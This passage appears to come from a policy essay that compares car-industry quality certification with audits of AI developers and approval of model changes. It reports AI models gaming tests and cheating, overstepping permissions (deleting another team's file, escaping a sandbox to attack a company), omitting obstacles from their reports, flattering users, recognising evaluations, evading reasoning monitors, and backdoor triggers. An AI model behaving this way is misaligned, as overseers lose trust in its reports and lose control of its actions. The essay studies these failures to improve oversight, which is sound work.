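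The regulation's list of threats shows why testing the vehicle wouldn't be enough. Some of the threats concern the car, such as a virus on a USB stick. Others concern the company's servers, which a hacker could use to attack vehicles or an employee could abuse. Testing a car wouldn't show who has access to those servers, just as testing a chatbot wouldn't show who has access to the computers that hold its weights.

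A carmaker normally can't get a vehicle type approved without a valid certificate for its management system. If it later loses the certificate, the authority must review the approvals that depended on it and may withdraw them. This gives the management audit much more force than it would have if the certificate were separate from vehicle approval.

Carmakers had developed some vehicles before they had certified systems, so the regulation made an exception. For most vehicle types first approved before July 2024, a carmaker that could not have developed the type under a certified system could instead show that it had given cybersecurity adequate attention. An AI scheme would need a similar exception for models trained before the first audits.

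It would also need an equivalent of the vehicle type. Under the regulation, two vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential features of their electronics and outside connections that affect cybersecurity. A carmaker therefore doesn't need a new approval for each car it builds. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone could define such types well for AI, because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing models. They would have developers report regularly on everything they are training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between, whether or not anyone calls the result a new model. That would work for disclosure, but someone approving a product still has to specify which product they have approved.

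### Whether the two approaches conflict

A company audit can show whether the developer would notice a dangerous model, whether staff could stop its release and whether a thief could steal it, while a model assessment can show what a particular version does under particular conditions. These findings mostly don't overlap, so a developer could do well on either and badly on the other.

Auditing the developer and assessing each model conflict when someone offers one as a substitute for the other, as the FDA hoped to do for some software. Both also need the same scarce experts, who have less time to test models if a scheme sends them to review management procedures. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that adding new kinds of oversight too early could spread resources thin. This scarcity is a reason to have ordinary auditors check the records and to reserve the experts for the tests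 and release decisions.

American proposals increasingly combine audits of the developer with assessments of each model. The FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan's office (2026) summarised it in July, would make developers publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, and the government would license independent verifiers for the very largest. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, and it also decides on individual releases.

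A scheme that both audits developers and assesses their models would have to connect the two. Regulation 155 does this by reopening a vehicle's approval when the manufacturer loses its certificate. The car-parts scheme connects them in the opposite direction, since a carmaker's complaint about bad parts can bring an auditor back to the plant. An AI scheme could do both. If a released model helped with attacks in a way the developer's tests should have caught, an auditor would return to find out how the developer missed it. If an auditor found that the developer had been reporting only two of every five test runs, someone would retest the models already approved based on those reports.

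## Whether a controlled training process implies a safe model

A carmaker can't burst-test every brake hose it buys, so it relies on the plant to make the next hose like the last one. The third premise of the argument from cars to AI is that outsiders can similarly infer from a developer's controlled training process that its next model will be safe. Manufacturers have a standard calculation for how far to trust such inferences about parts, but AI training lacks much of what that calculation requires.

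### Process capability

Suppose a plant turns steel shafts that must be 10.00 mm thick, give or take 0.05 mm, so any shaft between 9.95 and 10.05 mm is acceptable. No two shafts come off the lathe exactly alike. An engineer measures 100 of them and finds a mean of 10.01 mm and a standard deviation, written σ, of 0.008 mm. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the shafts scatter around the mean.) Process capability is a measure of how comfortably that scatter fits inside the tolerance. The usual index is called Cpk:

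Cpk = min(upper limit − mean, mean − lower limit) / 3σ

The mean here is 0.04 mm below the upper limit and 0.06 mm above the lower limit. The formula divides the smaller distance, 0.04 mm, by three standard deviations, 0.024 mm, to give 1.67. Carmakers commonly ask for about this value from a new process for an important dimension.

A Cpk of 1.67 means that the nearer limit is five standard deviations from the mean. If the thicknesses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one shaft in 3.5 million will be too thick. The engineer has used measurements of 100 shafts to estimate how many will be too thick among millions that the plant has not made yet. The third premise needs the same kind of inference.

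It holds only while the lathe keeps running as it did when the shafts were measured. If the cutting tool wears and the mean creeps up to 10.03 mm, Cpk falls to 0.83 and about one shaft in 160 is too thick. Plants therefore keep measuring a few shafts at regular intervals and plotting the results, so that someone can stop the lathe when the mean starts to move. The bell curve is also an assumption. Measuring a hundred shafts can show that the curve fits near the middle, but can't confirm that it correctly predicts an event as rare as one in 3.5 million.

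### What a training run lacks

The calculation needs a measurable property, a tolerance, many units and a stable process.

It is much harder to measure whether an AI model cheats than to measure the diameter of a shaft, for which two people with the same micrometer will get nearly the same reading. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both can be unreliable. Efroni proposes planting opportunities to cheat inside coding tasks, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This should count those cheats dependably, though the model may also find other ways to cheat.

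Asking the model about its behavior doesn't help much. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A shaft also comes with a drawing that lists the dimensions that matter. Nobody has a complete list of the properties that matter in a general-purpose model, so a tester could measure a hundred properties accurately and miss the one that causes harm.

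A developer can set tolerances for the properties it does measure, such as the minimum of 990 refusals in 1,000 requests in the earlier example of a failed safety test. But for some dangers, such as giving a useful answer to someone building a biological weapon, even one failure could be too many, and the tolerable failure rate may be too low for any affordable test to confirm.

The small number of units is a bigger problem. Because all copies of a model are identical, measuring more of them is like measuring one shaft repeatedly. The units that matter for the third premise are separately trained versions, and a developer makes few of those. Unlike shafts from one plant, these versions aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate safety documents for GPT-6 Cyber, for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna.

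Developers' training processes are not stable, because they use new data, new training methods and more computing power to make each model better than the last. The closest thing to a repeated process is probably the training of a family of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained those two models with "similar methods" to the larger GPT-6 Astra, and that this carried over advances in alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend. Similar methods might still differ in many ways, and a quality engineer would want to know what the differences were.

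A developer could run a real capability study on fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. It could apply the same fine-tuning recipe to the same starting model 50 times, changing only the random numbers that determine details like the order of the examples, and measure how much the 50 results differ. If two of them turned out badly, the developer would know that one good result is not enough reason to trust the recipe. But the study would apply only to that recipe and that starting model, and nobody could afford to repeat the largest training runs 50 times.

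### Three thousand prompts and ten models

Suppose a tester gives a model 3,000 prompts, picked at random from the kind it will receive in use, and finds no dangerous answers. If the model's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of this kind.

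A limit of one failure in a thousand may not be good enough, because a model that answers a million such prompts a day could still give 1,000 dangerous answers. To get the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need to run about three million prompts without a failure.

The result also depends on the prompts being typical, and attackers don't send typical prompts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, includes attempts to get past models' safeguards on chemical weapons. Attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time, one of the lower rates among the newest models. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

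With enough time and money, a tester can keep improving the estimate of one model's safety by running more prompts. The tester learns almost nothing from those prompts about the next model, because it will have different weights. To estimate how often the developer's process produces a bad model, the tester has to test many models and count the bad ones.

Suppose the developer has trained ten models in independent runs of an unchanged process, and all ten were acceptable. If the process produces a bad model with probability q, the chance of ten good ones in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 26%. So at 95% confidence, as before, a perfect record of ten models is still consistent with about a 26% chance that the next one is bad.

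The 26% is the highest rate consistent with the record, so it shouldn't be presented as the likely one. Someone who initially treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would put the chance of the eleventh model being bad at one in 12, or about 8%. A carmaker would not accept brake hoses with either defect rate. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% would take 59 acceptable models in a row, and 1% would take 299. At one model every two months, 59 models would take almost ten years.

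Real records are weaker than this because the assumptions are generous. Models in a family often start from the same weights and may share a fault that the tests miss, so ten of them can provide much less evidence than ten independent trials. The process also changes between models. A developer may well be right that its changes are improvements and that the next model should do better than the record suggests, but the support for that claim would come from its account of the changes, with little from the ten earlier models.

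### How much one developer's models differ

If each developer's models behaved much alike, the number of models would matter less, because two or three would be enough to show the pattern. Three sets of tests bear on whether they do.

Gray Swan measured how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) cheat on ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 such scenarios, and each model attempts every variant five times.

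The UK institute counted how often models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, for example by looking up the answer online or attacking a system outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the tests, gives the rates for all five models.

OpenAI built its test after an accident in July 2026, when some of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether the model accesses systems without permission. The results in the table are for models without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers.

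| Developer | Test | Share of runs with cheating or overstepping |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Ordinary agent tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Ordinary agent tasks | Claude Opus 5 14.1%; Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% |
| OpenAI | UK cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4 14.1%; GPT-5.5 11.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% |
| Anthropic | UK cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%; Claude Mythos Preview 7.8% |
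| OpenAI | Staying within permission | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%; GPT-6 Astra 0% |

The two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight. A buyer who knew only that Google had trained both could not have guessed this. The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the third premise, because the models come from different generations and nobody would expect Google to have made them the same way. The Gemini 4 models are closer together, at 8.0% to 19.5%. The uncertainty is also wide, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one between the two Google models.

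The UK results are more favourable to the premise. The differences between the three OpenAI models' cheating rates, each measured over 475 attempts, are small enough to be chance. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than any of the OpenAI models, so on these tasks, knowing the developer would have helped to predict how a model behaved. The institute thought that cheating depended largely on the techniques used in training, including alignment training. If so, a developer's methods affect how its models behave, and an auditor who understood those methods might learn something about the models.

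The mark may not hold for a developer's later models. Someone who had seen the three similar OpenAI models might have expected the next one to resemble them. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never overstepped in the test of staying within permission, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so almost half the time. OpenAI had a strong reason to work on this fault after the attack on Hugging Face. Still, a process that can improve a model's behaviour this much in one generation could presumably also make it worse.

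The next update improved some behavior and worsened others. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the safety document, reports that OpenAI also saw the models become easier to talk into breaking their rules and adjusted what they refuse.

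Adjusting a lathe can also improve one dimension and spoil another, but the engineer finds out by measuring the other dimensions on the drawing. OpenAI found the missing reports of obstacles because it had a test for them. Nobody would have noticed a decline in something untested, however well the company had documented the update.

Developers also rank differently on different properties. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in ordinary content, although its agents cheated more than OpenAI's. A single certificate for good model training would not have shown this difference to a buyer who cared mostly about hidden instructions.

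### How training on one thing changes another

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects, and about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were alarming. For instance, it gave harmful advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and gave their paper the same name.

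In one of their control experiments, which matters even more for certification, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become hostile. The difference apparently came from the reason given for writing the code, which took up a few words in each example.

If a developer trained a model on the original examples and followed its process exactly, an auditor might find no nonconformities. The developer could show an approved set of training data, a record of every setting and a signature at each stage. Its control plan for the data might cover where the examples came from and whether the company had the right to use them, but before 2025 it would have been unlikely to cover the motives of the imaginary users.

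Betley and colleagues used unusual training data, but later experiments found similar effects in training closer to what developers do. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported training a model on real coding tasks from the company's own programme, after giving it documents that described ways to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained it to, including trying to sabotage code for safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. According to Faisal, cheating learned in training again led to more serious problems in research that Anthropic published in August 2026.

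A sentence or two in the instructions can therefore determine whether a fault in one task spreads to others. The factory equivalent would be a hose whose strength depended on the wording of the work order.

Some of the research is more encouraging. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples undid emergent misalignment in the models they studied. The good effects of training can spread as well. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

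Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on cases like the ones in the test. The model's score on that test improved, but its results in separate audits of its behaviour did not. A developer that trained this way could show an auditor a falling failure rate and an orderly record of the training that produced it, even though the model would be no better outside the test.

These findings give some support to a modest version of the third premise. How a developer trains its models affects how they behave, and some methods appear to work better than others over a wide range of situations. An expert who examined the training could therefore make a better guess about the model than someone who knew nothing about it. But it would still be a guess, since even the people who designed the training were surprised in 2025.

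### Welding and heat treatment

The car industry also makes parts that it can't fully inspect. A weld may look perfect from outside but have hardly joined the metal underneath. The surest way to find out is to cut through it, which ruins the part. Heat treatment, which hardens steel by heating it and cooling it quickly, has the same problem. An inspector can measure hardness by pressing a small dent into the surface, but has to cut the part open to see how deep the hardening goes.

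Quality engineers call these special processes. ISO 9001 requires a company to validate such a process by showing in advance that it can achieve the intended result, and to revalidate it periodically. For a weld, the plant writes down the current, voltage, wire type and speed. A welder or robot makes trial pieces at those settings. A laboratory then cuts them up, polishes the cut faces, treats them with acid to make the joint visible and measures how deeply the metal has fused. If the results are good, the plant fixes the settings, monitors them in production and cuts up a sample at intervals. In a heat-treatment plant, engineers also place temperature sensors throughout the furnace, because a part in a cool corner may come out too soft.

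This is the best parallel in the car industry for training an AI model. Nobody can fully inspect a finished model either, because nobody can read its behaviour directly from the weights or test every possible prompt. So it makes sense to control what goes into the training. A developer could fix which data it uses, which filters it applies, what the training rewards and who may change any of these, then record whether the run stayed within the plan. It could also test versions saved partway through, much as a plant cuts up a weld mid-shift. If the cheating rate jumped between two saved versions, staff could look at what the model had been learning in between.

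Destructive testing is easier for AI. A plant that cuts up one weld has to infer that the next, uncut weld is similar. A developer can give testers an exact copy of the model it plans to release, so no such inference is needed. Without affecting the version that customers will use, the testers might fine-tune the copy until it stops refusing any requests, to find out how much information it can provide about making weapons.

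Cutting a weld in the right place reveals most of its flaws, and laboratory technicians know where to cut, what a good joint looks like and how deep the fusion must be. But testers can run millions of prompts through a copy of a model without finding the one that triggers unsafe behavior. They are also testing the finished model rather than the process that produced it, so their results can justify releasing that model while providing little evidence about the next one.

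The parallel between heat-treating steel and training a model is weakest on theory. Metallurgists know how steel changes at different temperatures and why slow cooling leaves it softer. They can work out which settings matter and how far each may vary, and they can check their answers against many decades of results. When a plant keeps its furnace within those limits, it has good reason to expect hard steel. An AI developer can keep a training run within its limits just as faithfully, but it doesn't know whether it has limited the right variables.

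Validation also covers only the range that the plant has tried. A plant that has validated a weld procedure on steel 3 mm thick has to make new trial pieces before using it on steel 12 mm thick. Developers of the most capable models are nearly always working outside the range they have validated, because each major model uses more computing power or newer methods than the models used to validate the process. The people who most want reassurance about a new model are asking about abilities that no earlier model had.

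An auditor could still usefully treat training as a special process and check the plan against the records. This could reveal that someone had used the wrong data, left test questions in the training material or changed what the training rewarded without telling anyone. Any of these mistakes could make a model worse, and a test of the finished model might miss the problem. A clean record would make it less likely that such mistakes had happened, but it would not justify releasing a model on less testing.

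### When the product can recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory, whereas a brake hose doesn't become harder to burst because it is in one. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a defeat device, software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers and nobody needs to steer. When the software detected this pattern, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

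More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, since the cars would have passed them all. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They found a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

AI models can also detect signs that they are being tested, such as a suspiciously tidy task or a folder of confidential files placed exactly where a dishonest agent would look. Some models write in their reasoning that the situation looks like an evaluation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which had already shown a lot. Mowshowitz argues that test results will become more misleading as this continues.

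A model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it, but testers can no longer tell from the test whether it does. In the example of the 3,000 prompts, the limit of one failure in 1,000 applied to prompts of the kind the model will receive in use. If the model can distinguish the tester's prompts from a customer's, the test prompts are not of that kind, and the calculation gives no limit on failures in use. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on staying within permission could reflect a real improvement, a model that recognised the set-up, or some of each.

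Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, but a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Training that rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests may teach the model to behave well specifically in those situations. Betley and colleagues showed that such a difference can be hard to detect. They trained one model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain phrase. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present, but a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen an apparently normal model.

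An investigator can read a car's software and find the lines that detect a test, but a model's weights contain no such lines. Testers can catch some cases by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. However, OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade monitors that read this reasoning, largely in tests that instructed them to do so. It also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitors in some tests.

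Certification makes the problem somewhat worse, because the natural choice for a certification scheme is a fixed, published test that treats every company alike. The emissions test had these features, which made it easy to recognise. A published AI test can also end up in the training data of later models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason, but private questions are less fair, since a developer that fails can't easily check whether the test was sound.

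Examining how a model behaves with real users would be the equivalent of driving the car on the road. A developer could sample real tasks, while protecting customers' privacy, and compare the cheating rate there with the rate in its tests. A large gap would be a warning. The developer could also build tests from real tasks, so that they are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Neither method works for the rarest and most dangerous uses, because a developer can't wait for customers to attempt them many times.

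An audit of the training process could find something that a test of the model can't. Suppose a developer notices that its model often writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, and trains it until the phrase disappears. The next test report will look better, but the model may still recognise tests as easily as before, and the testers will have lost their best sign of it. They couldn't discover this from the finished model, but an auditor who knew what to look for could see in the training records what the developer had rewarded, and ask why.

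## Which changes to a model would need fresh approval

A hose plant could switch to a cheaper rubber the week after its audit and keep its certificate. The fourth premise of the argument from cars to AI is that someone catches changes like this. In the car industry, the customer mostly does this. A supplier has to report a change before making it, and the customer can insist on approving the part again. AI developers change their products much more often, and they mostly decide which changes need new tests.

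### What a supplier submits for one part

The industry calls this step the production part approval process (PPAP). The customer wants evidence that the supplier has understood the drawing and that its process can make good parts at full production speed. AIAG, the trade association behind the PPAP manual, still sells the fourth edition, according to its *Quality Core Tools* page.

When a carmaker orders a new brake hose, the plant begins with a trial run. Omnex's *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP)* (2017), a set of training slides, specifies at least 300 consecutive parts, made on the production machines by production operators at the planned rate, so even perfect hoses from the development workshop don't count. The plant then puts together a file. The figures below are Ford's, from Huf Group's *Ford Motor Company Customer-Specific Requirements* (2025), in which Huf, a maker of vehicle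 locking systems, passes Ford's rules on to its own suppliers.

1. Design records. The plant numbers every dimension, material and note on the drawing, so that a reader can match each one to a result.
2. Failure analysis. For each production step, engineers list what could go wrong, what would happen to the car and what might cause it. A worn die in the crimping press, for example, could leave a fitting loose.
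3. Control plan. This sets out what workers measure, with which gauge and how often, and what they do about a bad reading.
4. Measurement study. Three operators each measure the same 10 fittings three times. If measuring error takes up less than 10% of the tolerance, the gauge is acceptable. If it takes up more than 30%, the gauge is not.
5. Capability study. The plant takes at least 125 measurements, in groups of five spread through the run, and calculates an index much like Cpk, which has to exceed 1.67.
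6. Test results. These cover everything numbered on the drawing, along with laboratory tests of the material and of performance.
7. Sample parts. The customer receives some hoses, and the plant keeps a master sample for later comparison.
8. Warrant. A manager signs a declaration about how the plant made the parts and whether they meet the requirements.

The customer then does its own checks. Astemo Americas, itself a car-parts maker, allows two weeks to measure a supplier's samples and may also try 300 of the parts in production, according to its *Quality Assurance Supplier Manual* (2026). It can approve the part, reject it or give interim approval, which lets the supplier ship for a limited time or up to a limited quantity while fixing a known fault.

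A certified supplier has to do this for every part, so a plant that makes 40 kinds of hose needs 40 signed warrants. Astemo Americas normally buys only from companies certified to IATF 16949, or to ISO 9001 with evidence that they also meet IATF 16949. It still asks for the whole file, and the certificate is just one of many documents in it.

Good management saves the supplier some paperwork. The customer chooses one of five levels of submission, based partly on the supplier's compliance with IATF 16949. At the lightest level, the supplier usually sends only the warrant, but it must still do all the work and keep the file in case the customer asks to see it.

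### The changes a supplier must report

The approval covers the part as the plant made it during the trial run. Astemo Americas requires a new submission whenever an engineering change alters the design, specification or material. Unless its quality staff waive the requirement, it also wants one when the supplier

- uses a different permitted material or construction
- brings in new or modified tools, or rearranges its equipment
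- changes the manufacturing process
- moves production to another plant
- changes the source of a material, a bought-in part or a service such as heat treatment
- restarts tooling that has stood idle for a year.

Omnex tells suppliers to report any change before making it, even one that seems trivial. Its examples include a change in inspection method. The customer can waive a new submission, but the supplier must still update the file and record who granted the waiver and when.

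The supplier therefore reports every change, and the carmaker decides which ones matter. If the supplier had to report only important changes, the carmaker would never hear about a new rubber that the supplier had wrongly judged equivalent to the old one.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, such as when a die wears down. For this reason, Ford's rules also require a smaller approval every 12 months, with full measurements and functional tests on at least five parts. Approval rules don't stop a supplier from concealing a change, as PIP did with its gel.

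The part-approval procedure was designed around dies and gauges. It fits software awkwardly, and the carmakers are still adapting it. Ford added a software appendix to its part-approval rules in June 2026, as IATF Global Oversight announced.

### Sorting the changes to a model

An AI developer can alter a product without changing the model's weights. It might rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message) or let the model send email. The table shows one possible way to match each change to the evidence it should require. Pretraining is the first and largest training run.

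| Change | Likely effect on behaviour | Evidence to resubmit | Should the company audit reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | Large and hard to predict, with possible new abilities | Full tests of capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, some by outsiders | In part, to check whether security and testing are adequate for a more capable model |
| Further training | Anything from slight to severe, sometimes in areas unrelated to the training | What the developer trained on and rewarded; behaviour tests on the final version; capability tests where the training could add dangerous skills | Only if the methods are new or earlier tests missed a serious fault |
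| New system prompt | Usually a change of tone or subject matter, occasionally much worse | Old and new text; a short standard test of behaviour and refusals | Only if someone bypassed the review |
| New tool access | The same tendencies, with greater consequences | Tests of the whole system with the tool, including malicious instructions hidden in what it reads | If the tool lets the model act outside the company |
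| Changed safety filter | More or fewer dangerous requests get through | Results before and after on the same attacks, plus some new attacks | If the change weakens protection against a severe risk |
| Wider internal use | The same tendencies, with more opportunities to do damage | Permissions, monitoring records and tests for exceeding permission | Yes, because the company's own controls are the main protection |

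Four of these six changes leave the weights unchanged, so a scheme that approved only weights would miss them. In July 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X after a change to its instructions. The change was live for 16 hours, and xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model.

The amount of work behind a change is a poor guide to its effect. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a few words in the training data about the reason for writing insecure code determined whether the model became hostile. A better test is whether the change undermines the evidence behind the last approval. Suppose testers approved a chatbot partly because it had no way to run the harmful programs it could write. Once the developer gives it a tool that runs code, that part of the evidence no longer applies, although earlier tests of which requests it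 refuses may still be useful.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a set of attacks, and the developer may make any change that lowers that rate by less than one percentage point without a new approval. Six changes of half a point each would bring the rate down to 96% without any new approval. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that went through a full review, rather than with the previous version, which may already block fewer attacks.

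A developer should have to report changes to its tests, as a supplier does when it changes its inspection method. A model can appear to improve because the developer has replaced a hard test with an easier one.

### Eighteen months between audits

Yearly audits are far too infrequent to catch most of these changes. The scheduling leeway that TÜV NORD describes allows a car-parts plant to go up to 18 months between visits.

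Some offices that support factories from another site need an audit only about every two years, but DQS notes that offices doing design work need one every year, with the same three months' leeway. Training a model would presumably count as design work.

OpenAI launched at least 11 model versions in the 12 months to early December 2026: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.1 Terra, an updated GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Some came out together, so there were about nine releases. At that rate, 16 versions would appear in an 18-month gap between audits, and an auditor who had studied the tests for the first would return to find models several generations newer.

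Even this count leaves out many changes, because developers can update a model without renaming it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during its first year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Counting new system prompts, filters and tools would add many more.

More frequent audits wouldn't solve the problem either. The worst of those five updates was in full use for about three days before OpenAI began withdrawing it, so a monthly audit would probably have missed it.

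### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who had mental health difficulties or had come to depend emotionally on the chatbot.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

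Before release, the automated evaluations gave little cause for concern, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced OpenAI staff who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the new version despite their unease because the evaluation and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

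More than one control failed. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems. But none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In part approval, a customer's engineer could notice a dimension on the drawing with no measurement beside it, even without knowing how the part would fail. A similar approval file for GPT-4o, with a result beside each requirement in the Model Spec, might have exposed the missing test before release.

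The release rule was also weak, because the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its measures of problems such as deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop a release. Even a clear warning about the model's personality would have counted for less than a failed test on weapons.

OpenAI gave customers little warning of the change. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it prominently, and its release notes included too little about what had changed. A business that had built an advice service on a model updated this way would have been selling a different product without knowing it. By contrast, Astemo Americas requires suppliers to put a special tag on the outside of the box when they first ship an approved new or changed part.

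OpenAI recovered quickly. By Sunday it saw that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began rolling everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed its release process. It said it would:

- test for sycophancy before release
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement
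- give more weight to staff who try out the model by hand
- sometimes let volunteers use a model early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

An auditor could check most of these promises, for example by asking for an example of a release that OpenAI delayed because of testers' comments. But an outside approver who saw the same good scores and the same vague unease might well have approved the original update too. To stop it, the approver would have needed either its own test for sycophancy or the habit of checking the list of tests against the Model Spec.

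### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation 156 applies to vehicle software, which carmakers can now change after a car is on the road. It requires carmakers to have their system for managing updates certified and each vehicle type approved. Regulation 155 has the same two requirements for cybersecurity.

Before releasing an update, the carmaker must check and record whether it affects anything the authorities have approved, such as braking, steering or emissions, or adds a function that the vehicle did not have at approval. If the update affects an approval, the carmaker must return to the approval authority, which may accept the documents, ask for more tests or require a new approval. The carmaker can release other updates without asking, but the authority can inspect its records.

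The regulation also uses an identification number for software relevant to an approval, and this number changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can then tell whether a car has the approved software. A similar number for an AI system could cover the weights, system prompt, filters and tools, and change whenever any of them did. Customers could then see that the product had changed even if its name had not.

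The authority lets a certified carmaker sort its own updates because it has examined how the carmaker sorts them. This would be a good use for an AI developer's certificate too.

Deciding which updates need approval would be harder for an AI developer than for a carmaker. Carmakers can compare an update with a list of regulated functions. Their engineers can usually tell which parts of the software control the brakes, but nobody can say which of a model's weights control flattery. OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update was minor, so it would probably have classed it as needing no approval.

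### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In December 2022, three months after the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot, Congress authorized the agency to approve predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a medical device manufacturer describes future changes when it applies for approval of the device. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

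For AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, includes a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an app that detects irregular heart rhythms might plan to retrain it every six months on new recordings. The protocol could specify where the recordings come from and how the maker keeps the test recordings separate. It could also require the new version to detect at least 95% of known cases without raising more false alarms than the old one. The maker can't release a version that fails to meet this requirement. If the maker wants the app to detect a different disease, it normally has to submit a new application.

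Under the plan, the regulator judges the test before anyone knows the result, which reverses the usual order. This removes some of the temptation OpenAI faced when a nearly finished update had good scores and a few unhappy testers. It also saves time for both the regulator and the developer.

Unlike a general-purpose model, the heart app has one job and a fairly clear measure of success. A developer could write a sensible plan for adjusting a filter, because it knows what the filter should block, but not for a new pretraining run meant to produce abilities that no one has seen yet. A plan also catches only the problems it tests for. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o in early 2025, the plan would probably have left out sycophancy, and the update would have passed.

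### Findings that expire

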